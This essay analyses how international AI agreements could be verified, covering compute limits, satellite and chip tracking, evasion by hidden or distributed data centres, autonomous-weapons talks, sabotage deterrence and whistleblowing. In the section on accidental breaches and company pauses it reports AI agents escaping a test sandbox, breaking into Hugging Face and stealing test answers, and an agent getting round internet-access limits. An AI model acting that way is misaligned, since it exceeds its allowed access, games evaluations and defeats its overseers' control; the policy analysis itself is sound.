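To train a large model, a developer runs thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations the chips perform, measured in FLOP. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which would forbid training above a set amount of compute. The proposal by Scher and colleagues sets the limit at 10²⁴ FLOP, another sets it at 10²⁵, and the other two set it at 10²⁷.

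A rough calculation turns these limits into buildings. The H100, a widely used chip made by Nvidia, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Suppose that a developer gets 40 per cent of that in practice and trains for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. A run of C operations then needs

N = C ÷ (10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶)

chips. Each chip needs roughly a kilowatt of power, including its share of the surrounding equipment.

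| Training compute | H100s needed for 100 days | Approximate power | Would satellites find an undisguised site? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 290,000 | 290 megawatts | Yes |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 29,000 | 29 megawatts | Yes |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 2,900 | 2.9 megawatts | Perhaps not |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 290 | 0.29 megawatts | Almost certainly not |

The last column relies on Koopmanschap and Barten, who estimate that sites can be reliably detected down to about 10,000 H100s, or 10 megawatts. Epoch AI, a research group that maps data centres from satellite images and building permits, explains in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* that the massive chillers at large sites are hard to hide. A site with 10,000 H100s would fit into about 2,000 square metres but would need a row of cooling towers. Only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have cooling towers. The chillers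 at a 1,000-chip site would look like those of a hotel or supermarket. A hundred chips would fit into a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

The figure of 10,000 is based on one small test. A program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below it. A program that could spot half of all small sites would still miss all four one time in 16. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the figure comes from a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

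Electricity records could help identify a data centre, because it draws nearly the same power day and night, whereas most shops and offices do not. But Bitcoin mines and some factories also draw steady power, and a foreign government would have to get the records from the power company or steal them. A state could also generate its own power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts, which is within the range of the largest naval reactors.

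Heat is more useful for watching a known site than for finding a hidden one. SatVu, which sells thermal satellite images, claims in *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* that its images show when a data centre starts operating, often before the owner announces it. This is a sales claim, but a plausible one, because almost all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat.

All these figures apply only if nobody is trying to hide the building. If somebody is, Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders could not rule out a secret site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they expect a site at the upper end of that range to be hard to hide.

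### Hiding data centres under the sea or in many small pieces

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines hiding 100,000 H100s in an underwater data center. Seawater would cool the chips well, and existing undersea power cables can carry far more than the 150 to 200 megawatts they might need. Thermal satellites would probably not detect the heat unless the water was shallow and calm.

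Repairs are the main obstacle to hiding a data center underwater. When Meta trained one of its Llama 3 models on 16,384 H100s, faults interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. If faults rise in proportion to the number of chips, a data center with 100,000 would have one every half hour. Many repairs require a technician to unplug or clean a part by hand. Construction would also be conspicuous, because it would involve shipyards that can build submarine-like hulls and a small fleet of cable-laying ships. Teague and colleagues conclude that a cheater would more likely put the chips underground or disguise the site as a factory.

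A developer evading the ban could also spread its chips across many sites. Scher and colleagues would require owners to register any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, but thousands of smaller clusters could train a model together over the internet. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes a simulation of such networks and a rule change that would also count the chips' memory. The change would nearly double the developer's costs and require five times as many sites, bringing the total to tens of thousands, all with technicians who might reveal the project.

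MIRI considers it highly unlikely that anyone could keep such a network secret. This is plausible for a frontier model, but MIRI wants the agreement, and the simulation extrapolates from experiments smaller than the runs it is meant to predict. It also assumes that the authorities have already found most of the world's chips.

### Tracing chips through sales

Chips are easier to track than buildings because few companies can make them. One Taiwanese firm, TSMC, manufactures nearly all the most advanced ones, and one Dutch firm, ASML, makes the machines TSMC needs. Koopmanschap and Barten expect an agreement to work well for new chips because its members could track each one from the factory or, if necessary, halt production.

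Chips already sold are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Much of the rest probably has an identifiable owner too, but they estimate about a million chips would remain unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip also does not reveal where it is. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports that the data centres Epoch AI had located by November 2025 held only about 15 per cent of the computing power manufacturers had delivered. Epoch AI had looked only for large sites, so a government could find many more.

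Sales records can also go out of date or be false. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates, with 90 per cent confidence, that smugglers brought the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China through 2025. The median, 660,000, would be roughly a third of China's total computing power. Indictments and press investigations document nearly 300,000, so the lower end is well supported. The United States was trying to stop this trade with export controls, although they were weaker than the proposed agreements would be.

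The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has tried to estimate how much a government could hide from a much stricter regime. Its Plan A imagines an American–Chinese agreement under which each side locates the other's chips and moves them into monitored data centres. The project estimates, in a passage from the plan quoted in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, that China could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. It has 80 per cent confidence in that range, assuming that China begins a year before the agreement and that both governments are competent. The project says its members disagreed about the analysis and remain very uncertain.

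For the 20.2 million chips that Epoch AI counted, this range amounts to about 20,000 to 280,000 chips. Even 20,000, if they were all H100s, could complete a large run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about five months. A violation could therefore go undetected even if an agreement accounted for 99.9 per cent of the world's chips.

A secret project is also more likely to be exposed the longer it runs. If the chance of exposure were 5 per cent each month, an invented figure, the project would have a 77 per cent chance (0.95⁵) of staying secret for five months, but only about a 0.2 per cent chance (0.95¹²⁰) of staying secret for ten years. The true monthly figure is unknown, and would depend on the number of staff, their willingness to report violations, and the quality of foreign intelligence.

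### What spies could add

Intelligence agencies could also use methods other than satellites. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that they could watch for AI researchers who suddenly change their behaviour, look for front companies, and penetrate rival agencies. They could also trace payments for chips. Such methods helped to expose secret nuclear sites, and defectors revealed most of what the West learned about Biopreparat.

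*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that AI research would be harder to detect than past weapons programmes, because its only conspicuous physical inputs are chips and data centres, and it needs relatively few chips. A nuclear programme needs uranium and unusual factories. A dozen people could test a new training method on equipment that looks like any university's, so detecting violations of a ban on discovering better methods would depend heavily on human sources.

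### A known data centre can hide a forbidden run

A violator may be able to use a registered site instead of a secret one. A registered site with 100,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 29 days. Satellite images would show the same chillers running whether the chips were training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, treat hidden chips and the misuse of chips at known sites as separate problems. They describe six ways to check on runs that use thousands of chips for several months. Three would monitor the hardware, through security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between them, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and intelligence work by other governments.

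Such a check might use the power sensors. An owner would declare every job its chips had done, and inspectors would repeat a sample on computers that both sides trust. They would also estimate the chips' total work from the power readings. If the declared jobs accounted for only 80 per cent of that total, the owner would have to explain the rest. Baker and colleagues warn that a cheat might disguise forbidden work as permitted work, and they list reliable tests for such disguises among the unsolved problems.

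The working paper, which draws on 18 expert interviews and had not been formally peer reviewed, concludes that states could eventually be confident in these methods, each of which could work on its own if fully developed. Until much more research is done, according to the paper, cheats would probably be able to get round the hardware checks. The paper includes satellite images only as a supplement. It describes only intelligence work as possibly feasible without the other side's cooperation, and calls the effectiveness of that work "unclear".

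The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative reached a similar conclusion in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025). It thinks checking data centres could become possible within a few years, given serious effort. Governments would have to install monitoring hardware and build a data centre that both sides trust to analyse evidence without revealing secrets. They would also have to negotiate the hardware's installation, as Washington and Moscow did with the missile sensor under the INF Treaty. Neither study offers a way to learn from outside what a data centre is computing.

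### How a compute limit weakens

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of r each year, a model that needs C₀ today will need

C₀ ÷ rᵗ

after t years. With r = 3, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 10²⁶ ÷ 27, or about 3.7 × 10²⁴, after three years. By the earlier arithmetic, the number of H100s for a 100-day run would fall from 29,000 to about 1,100. It would pass the 10,000 that satellites can reliably find after about one year. A patient cheat need not even wait, since 10,000 H100s could complete the original run in about 290 days.

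Estimates of r differ widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6, taken from a 2024 study. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares several estimates. One, based on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, is that the compute needed halved every 8.4 months, which makes r about 2.7. Another is 3.22, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 1.54 to 6.75, but it is only an indirect guide to the cost of training models because it is based on the falling price of running them at a fixed score on a science test. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines models' scores on many tests and estimates r at about 6, or about 9 for the most efficient models.

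| Yearly fall in compute needed | What 10²⁶ FLOP becomes after three years | H100s for a 100-day run |
|---|---|---|
| 1.54-fold | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 7,900 |
| 2.7-fold | 5.1 × 10²⁴ | 1,500 |
| 3-fold | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 1,100 |
| 6-fold | 4.6 × 10²³ | 130 |
| 9-fold | 1.4 × 10²³ | 40 |

Every row ends below 10,000 chips. The cheat would need a small data centre or a few cabinets, depending on the estimate, and satellites might miss either. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives a range of 3 to 40 for the most efficient models. At 40, a single H100 could do the whole run in about 45 days by the end of the third year. That is hard to believe, which suggests that nobody should extend the highest estimates that far.

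Progress may be slower at small scales. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that the best-known improvements help large runs much more than small ones. An earlier study put the total gain over ten years at 22,000-fold, or about 2.7-fold a year, but at around 10¹⁶ FLOP the gain could be only 20-fold, or about 1.35-fold a year. Most of the measured progress also came from a single design change, the switch to the transformer, and such changes can't be counted on to come regularly. A cheat with a small cluster might therefore benefit less than the table implies. But this is limited reassurance, because runs of 10²³ or 10²⁴ FLOP are millions of times larger than 10¹⁶.

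A treaty could respond by lowering its limit every year, but each reduction would cover more buildings, and these would be harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that searching for hidden sites would fail sooner than tracking new chips or monitoring known sites. Scher and colleagues start with a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, which gives more protection against future improvements, but satellites could not enforce it even on the first day. A limit of 10²⁷ FLOP would be much easier to monitor but would leave most current AI development legal.

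### Whether one hidden run would matter

The American government accepted in the 1960s that it might fail to detect a single bomb in orbit, because one bomb would not be a militarily significant breach. But the owner of a forbidden AI model can copy it, so one successful training run could supply every office of an army or intelligence service that had enough chips to run the copies.

A strict ban makes a single breach more valuable, which raises G, the gain from undetected cheating. The largest training runs have been growing about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If that continued, a hidden run at today's largest scale would soon be unremarkable, but under a ban that stopped everyone else, the same run could produce the most capable model in the world.

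Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, a blog post whose author helped to write the plan, is more reassuring. It estimates that the United States and China could locate 98.5 per cent of chips. According to the post, the AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project using the other 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage, which would give investigators that long to find the project before it became dangerous.

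The estimate is credible only under the plan's conditions. Members of the agreement would keep building capable AI in monitored data centres but restrict research into better methods, so that a project with few chips could not catch up by using other developers' ideas. The margin would be shorter if the methods leaked, or if the hidden model was dangerous without being the world's best, as a model that could help somebody design a biological weapon could be.

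### What a finished model does

A ban on AI that impersonates people would be easy to check in a public product. Any journalist or customer could ask a chatbot whether it was human, and a government could repeat the test thousands of times. If somebody used a chatbot for fraud, the victims might complain, but they might not know they had been talking to a machine.

Outsiders have little evidence of what a model does if they cannot use it. A company might discover in private tests that its model could copy itself to other computers, or an intelligence service might use a private model to imitate foreign officials. Running a finished model takes far less computing than training it, so neither activity would need a new building. Intercepted messages or a leaked record could expose either one, but an outsider would first need a reason to look.

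Testing the model itself requires access to it. Baker and colleagues give the example of a rule requiring developers, before they release a new model widely, to measure how much it would help someone obtain weapons of mass destruction. Inspectors would have to confirm that they had received the same model the developer was using and that the test results were genuine. Even a perfect check would show only that the developer had followed the rule. Baker and colleagues leave open whether any particular test score means a model is safe.

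### Weapons that choose their own targets

An autonomous weapon compares what its sensors detect with a stored description of its targets, so the person who launched it may not know exactly what it will hit or when. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that public information does not always show how much humans were involved in a particular attack.

Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth, who study military technology, explained in 2022 why outsiders would struggle to verify limits on autonomous weapons. Autonomy depends on software, which can differ between two otherwise identical drones. One might require a soldier to study the video and approve each strike, while the other attacks as soon as the picture matches its target list. Satellite images could show how many drones an army has, but not which software they run. An army could also show inspectors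 the version that requires approval and install the other the next day.

If a drone changes course to chase a moving lorry while jamming blocks its radio link to the operator, a computer is probably steering it. But the operator may have chosen the lorry before the link failed, or may be steering the drone through a fibre-optic cable, which needs no radio. An enemy who captures a drone may be able to read its software and learn what it could do, but not necessarily which setting its crew had used. Blinding lasers were similarly hard to check, because inspectors could measure a laser's beam but couldn't tell from it what the laser was for.

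Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which includes the laser protocol. The convention's review conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, gave a group of government experts two years to develop an international instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty finished by the end of 2026, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

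Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, and the convention's 128 parties decide by consensus. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had unsuccessfully proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. Earlier in the week, several meetings were cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a significant achievement, while the Red Cross called it a missed opportunity.

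The wider membership of the United Nations has been more willing to negotiate. In October 2026, 163 states supported a General Assembly committee's resolution calling for negotiations on an autonomous weapons instrument. The vote did not commit them to binding rules, and many of them have no prospect of building advanced autonomous weapons.

A binding treaty could still lack inspectors, as the laser protocol does. The Oxford Martin initiative expects severe political obstacles to detailed checks on mobile AI devices in sensitive fields such as weapons. An army that let foreigners read its targeting software would also be showing them how to deceive it. The coalition Stop Killer Robots wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, as well as any that humans cannot meaningfully control. The rule on targets would be easier to check, because investigators could establish that a drone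 had hit a person, though they would still have to show that the software had chosen that person.

### Threatening sabotage instead of inspecting

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a form of restraint that needs neither a treaty nor inspectors. It argues that no superpower will accept a large disadvantage in AI, so states will disable any rival project that seems likely to produce superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The methods could range from secret sabotage to open cyberattacks and bombing.

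In the earlier arithmetic, this raises L, the loss from being caught, and can also remove the gain. The state that discovers the project acts alone, so it does not have to wait for a Security Council resolution that the offender could veto. But it has to act before the run is complete, because afterwards the owner can copy the model to other places, and destroying the data centre would no longer destroy the model.

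The threat also depends on intelligence good enough to choose a target. Teague and colleagues point out that a state must locate its rival's computers before it can deter their use. It must also judge what the computers are doing, which it cannot learn from satellites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide. If one of them contained a forbidden project and an intelligence agency wrongly suspected only 1 per cent of the others, its list would include three to 13 innocent sites as well as the guilty one. Most attacks on the listed sites would then hit innocent ones, perhaps in a country with nuclear weapons.

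*Against racing to AGI* (2025), which opposes a race to build human-level AI, also warns that deterrence by sabotage could lead to military escalation. It argues that the danger would grow if AI projects became resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage. A missile strike would then be the only remaining threat, and it is more likely to start a war and perhaps less believable for that reason. Supporters could reply that nuclear deterrence has held despite the same risk, but a nuclear attack is unmistakable, whereas a state deciding whether to sabotage an AI project would have to interpret ambiguous evidence about something that had not yet happened.

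Deterrence by sabotage may also make the necessary intelligence harder to collect. A state under threat of attack has reason to spread its chips among smaller sites or move them underground, because rivals who know where the chips are can target them. Under an inspection agreement, the state can instead reassure its rivals by revealing those locations.

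## 2023–2026: incentives to break an AI ban, and whether researchers would expose it

Satellites and spies matter less if nobody wants to break a ban, or if the people doing the forbidden work would report it. Low demand explains much of why the bans on orbital bombs and weather weapons have been observed, and geneticists have exposed some colleagues who broke the rules. Whether low demand or insider reporting would help an AI ban depends heavily on what the ban forbids.

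### Bans that might enforce themselves

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI may develop, points out in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that almost nobody eats sand. People don't need a treaty or an inspector to stop them, because sand is bad for whoever eats it. If an uncontrollable AI system would destroy its owner along with everyone else, building one would be equally foolish, and a ban would need little more than good information about the danger.

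Grace makes the argument with three simple two-player games in which each player decides whether to build. In the first, an ordinary arms race, a player loses one unit by building, and a player who builds alone takes ten units from the other. Each player does better by building, whatever the other does. In the second, if either player builds, it destroys everything, so building makes no sense even if the other might build. In the third, building destroys everything half the time, and each player does best by copying the other.

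Her payoffs also show where one game turns into another. Let d be the chance that building ends in disaster, whether one player builds or both do. A player who builds alone can expect

9 × (1 − d) − 11 × d = 9 − 20d,

which is better than nothing only if d is below 45 per cent. If the rival is already building, a player who holds back loses ten units either way, to the rival or to the disaster. A player who joins in can expect to lose 1 + 10d, which is less than ten if d is below 90 per cent.

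| Chance of disaster, as the player sees it | If the rival holds back | If the rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Below 45% | Build | Build |
| 45% to 90% | Hold back | Build |
| Above 90% | Hold back | Hold back |

Grace stresses that the numbers are made up, and human extinction would be a far greater loss than ten times a research budget. If the loss from disaster is 200 units instead of ten, a player whose rival is holding back should also hold back once d is above about 4 per cent. But the 90 per cent threshold stays the same, because holding back gives no protection from a disaster that the rival causes. Higher stakes therefore make a ban easier to maintain while everyone observes it, but not once somebody breaks it.

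The players may also disagree about d, the chance of disaster. With the original payoffs, suppose one government puts it at 60 per cent and its rival puts it at 20 per cent. The rival will build whatever the first government does. Knowing this, the first government will build too, even though it thinks disaster is more likely than not. A self-enforcing ban therefore needs every party capable of building to be worried. According to Grace, the median AI researcher in surveys at the time put the chance that AI would destroy humanity at only 5 to 10 per cent.

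Owners also earn more as their systems improve, so they have a reason to stop as late as they dare. Suppose a system earns its owner one unit for each point of capability but costs the owner 100 units if it passes an unknown point and escapes control. One developer thinks that point is equally likely to be anywhere from 50 to 100, and another thinks the same of the range from 80 to 100. Each expects to earn the most by stopping where its own range begins, so the first stops at 50 and the second at 80. The second developer sees no risk in stopping there, but by the first's estimate there is a 60 per cent chance that it has already lost control.

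Grace argues that a cautious side need not race against a reckless one. In one of her models, AI built without safety work has only a 7 per cent chance of causing doom, and a player who puts everything into safety gives up any chance of winning. Working on safety is still the better choice for that player, because half of the work also benefits the rival, and a fairly safe AI built by the rival is better for the player than an unsafe one it builds itself. The result depends on the rival learning about the safety work and using it, which is less likely between governments that keep their research secret.

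*Most Technologies Aren't Races*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, adds that if AI is just another technology, nobody has to worry much about coming second. Its author thinks the scenarios where winning does matter are also the ones where developers have most reason to worry about controlling what they build.

Companies behave as if they were racing, but Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, argues that people can race without having good reason to. She imagines cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do, when nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers. This is a fair reply to anyone who infers from the companies' hurry that moving fast must benefit them. For predicting whether a ban would hold, however, what companies believe about the benefits of racing matters more than whether they are right. Biopreparat likewise depended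 on what Soviet officials believed about germ weapons.

### Technologies that people declined to pursue

Grace also disputes the idea that people always build whatever is profitable. She points out that American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium was killing about 500,000 people a year. She also notes that Alexander Fleming observed mould's effect on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939. The penicillin delay shows that strong demand does not guarantee quick development, but not that an agreement could have prevented penicillin.

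AI Impacts has looked for cases in which somebody could have gained a lot from a technology but held back out of concern for others. Jeffrey Heninger studied three of them, and AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws out the lessons:

- Geoengineering, in the form of reflecting sunlight to cool the planet, could bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year at a thousandth of the cost. Scientists and environmental groups have prevented even small experiments.
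- Nuclear power would have saved some countries tens of billions of dollars a year. Italy banned it, and safety rules made American plants about ten times as expensive to build.
- Human challenge trials, in which doctors deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine, might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month. Researchers did not run the first one for a covid vaccine until after regulators had approved several vaccines tested in the usual way.

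These sums are much larger than anything at stake in human cloning or blinding lasers. But the benefits would have gone mostly to the public, and AI Impacts calls this the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show strong resistance to temptation. A drug company could not have charged for every life that an earlier vaccine would have saved. AI Impacts expects AI developers to keep more of the value, and cites Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI as a sign that investors agree.

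In two of the three cases, a regulator or ethics board could also refuse permission. AI Impacts observes that such bodies are blamed for approving something harmful but get little credit for approving something good, so they lean towards refusal. Restraint in geoengineering depended more on a taboo among scientists, which proved fragile. After the editor of a leading climate journal broke it in 2006, the number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold within two years, though opponents continued to block outdoor experiments.

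AI Impacts thinks a similar taboo would be harder to establish in AI, where many people have already built careers. It also doubts that partial success would be enough, because a single AI system might endanger everyone, whereas preventing half of all nuclear plants prevents roughly half the harm. AI Impacts looked specifically for examples of restraint, so its three cases show that people sometimes resist a valuable technology, but not how often.

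### What a violator would gain

AI red lines differ as much in their value to a violator as weather weapons did from germ weapons.

| Forbidden act | What a violator could gain | Who would suffer most |
|---|---|---|
| Letting a model copy itself beyond its owner's control | Almost nothing | The owner and other computer users |
| Using AI to impersonate people | Money from fraud, or influence | The people deceived |
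| Using weapons that choose human targets | Faster attacks that need no radio link | Enemy soldiers and civilians |
| Letting AI systems design their own successors | Possibly a lead over every rival | Everyone, if the owner loses control |

The first ban is most like a ban on eating sand, since no company wants to lose control of its own product. The second and third protect people other than the violator, so they need an outside penalty. The fourth is the hardest, because breaking it might benefit the violator more than any weapon discussed so far, and people disagree about the danger.

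Even the first ban could fail by accident. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the agents stole the answers to the test. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, add that OpenAI had deliberately left its safeguards off during the evaluation. OpenAI had nothing to gain from a break-in, but it accepted more risk to learn how capable its models were.

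### Company pauses and promises in 2026

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, once promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in February 2026 that the company had dropped this pledge from its safety policy and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) that in June Anthropic became the first leading developer to call for a globally coordinated way to pause. These positions are consistent if Anthropic sees itself in the middle row of the first table, where a player holds back only if its rivals do.

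Several companies stopped work after their own systems misbehaved. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the Hugging Face break-in had forced the company to pause training. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its newest models' training for two weeks, and on 31 August Anthropic said it had suspended its riskier training exercises for several weeks. In September OpenAI announced a wider pause after an agent got round the limits on its internet access. The Wall Street Journal then reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of a model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests.

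These pauses were probably expensive, so they are evidence that a company will hold back when it has just seen a danger in its own systems. They are weaker evidence that companies would obey a ban. Each company decided for itself what to stop and when it would be safe to start again, and a company that has just lost control of its agents has commercial reasons to fix the fault before selling them.

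On 29 September six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. It deals more with how a company manages its work than with what it may build, so a company could honour the accord while developing anything on the list of red lines.

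The commercial pressure to break an AI ban would be very strong. Axios estimates that about 40 per cent of the American stock market now depends on expectations about AI. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes a discussion draft of a federal law that would fine the largest developers up to $1 million a day for breaking rules on safety plans, audits and incident reports. That is at most $365 million a year. If breaking a rule were worth $10 billion, the size of Microsoft's investment, and a year of fines were the only penalty, then by the earlier formula the chance of detection would have to exceed 96 per cent to deter a company.

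### Why a company's restraint says little about a state's

A government can still inspect, fine or close down a company that pauses. In June 2026 the United States used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models from the public, and lifted the controls at the end of the month. No government has comparable power over the United States or China. A state can also classify a project and fund it without customers, so the lawsuits and lost sales that might discipline a company would hardly affect a state.

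States may also value the banned capability more. Lau, Frame and Lennett report that in the same month as the export controls, Trump ordered the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. The government was restraining companies while speeding up its own use of their products.

In one dispute, a state directly penalised a company for restraint. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for mass surveillance inside the United States or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by designating the company a supply chain risk, and OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to take over the arrangement, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*. Anthropic kept to its limits, but whether that prevented AI from being used for those purposes depended on its rivals, because the Pentagon could turn to another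 supplier.

Many American officials and developers also fear that a slowdown would give China the lead. Reuters reported that on 25 September the two governments agreed to open a dialogue on AI, and that the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents. Washington and Moscow talked about orbital weapons for years before either accepted a limit, so a dialogue may be a useful start. But it is not yet evidence that either government would give up a military advantage. A company's pause is hardly evidence of that either, because neither government took part in it.

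### AI researchers compared with geneticists

If the incentive to break a ban is strong, someone needs to notice violations. Geneticists have sometimes done so, but AI researchers would start with some disadvantages.

| | Genetics | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Shared norm | Wide agreement against cloning babies; disagreement about editing embryos | Support for being able to slow down; little agreement on what to forbid |
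| Openness | University scientists need to publish | Leading companies keep many methods and results secret |
| Gatekeepers | Ethics boards, funders and journals | Managers, investors and suppliers of chips |
| Legal penalties | Prison in some countries | Mostly fines, and no American ban on superintelligence |
| People who know | Usually a small team and a few confidants | Probably hundreds for the largest models |

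Gatekeepers make the biggest difference. Martin Cline depended on his university and the National Institutes of Health, and both could punish him. An AI company can pay for its own research and does not need a journal to accept the result. Its suppliers could refuse to sell it chips, but only if they knew what the chips were for.

American law adds little so far. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found three proposals in the Senate that September: one for an emergency shutdown mechanism, one for a ban on superintelligence and one for safety rules. Senators told her that none was advancing. The lawmakers behind three state AI laws therefore turned to the companies. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), they wrote that coordinated efforts to pace development were probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

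The last row of the table favours an AI ban. He Jiankui could edit embryos with a handful of helpers, whereas a company that trained a forbidden model would need engineers, data centre staff and managers. Some of them would probably object, but it is unclear whether they would have anywhere to report their concerns or could bear the consequences of doing so.

### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face break-in, people who work at the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures that day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and more than 1,200 the next day. The signatories came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and several smaller firms.

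The statement says that AI may soon automate AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. It asks the American government to support an international effort to build the technical and political tools for slowing development, but does not call for a pause. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes the statement as a request for brakes and notes that the signatories disagree with one another.

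The letter is useful but limited evidence of a shared norm. The biologists who asked for a pause in 1974 gave up experiments of their own, while the people who signed the letter in 2026 kept working. They had a reason to, since every company and country is, according to the letter, under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and one engineer who resigned would probably be replaced. But the norm doesn't forbid anything yet, so researchers can't use it to decide when to report a colleague.

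Signing was also fairly safe. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording. Employees who signed were mostly agreeing with their bosses, so the number of signatures is weak evidence of how many would defy them.

Other letters give a better idea of whether researchers would speak out against their employers. In 2026, nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees urged their companies to resist the Pentagon's demands in its dispute with Anthropic, although both companies stood to gain a contract. In June 2024, only 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a letter complaining that confidentiality agreements stopped them from warning the public. That letter asked for less than a ban, but it criticised the signatories' own employers. The numbers are only roughly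 comparable, because concern about AI also grew between 2024 and 2026.

Much larger groups outside the companies have gone further. A 2023 letter from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, called for a pause in giant AI experiments and drew more than 30,000 signatures, according to the Indian magazine Shaastra. A later letter from the same group drew more than 50,000. It asked governments to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. Most of the people who signed would never see a breach of a ban, so they could not expose one.

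### What happens to an employee who speaks

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, risked losing nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to promise never to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) uses his case to argue that the law would have given him little help.

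The United States has no general whistleblower law. A federal act of 1989 protects government employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to the public, but most protection for private employees covers only reports of particular kinds of illegal conduct. Most state laws also require a violation. California's AI law, SB 53, protects some warnings about danger, but only if the danger is catastrophic, defined as more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. Sayidali and colleagues imagine an OpenAI employee who had foreseen the Hugging Face break-in and warned the government. They think it is unclear whether any law would have protected that employee.

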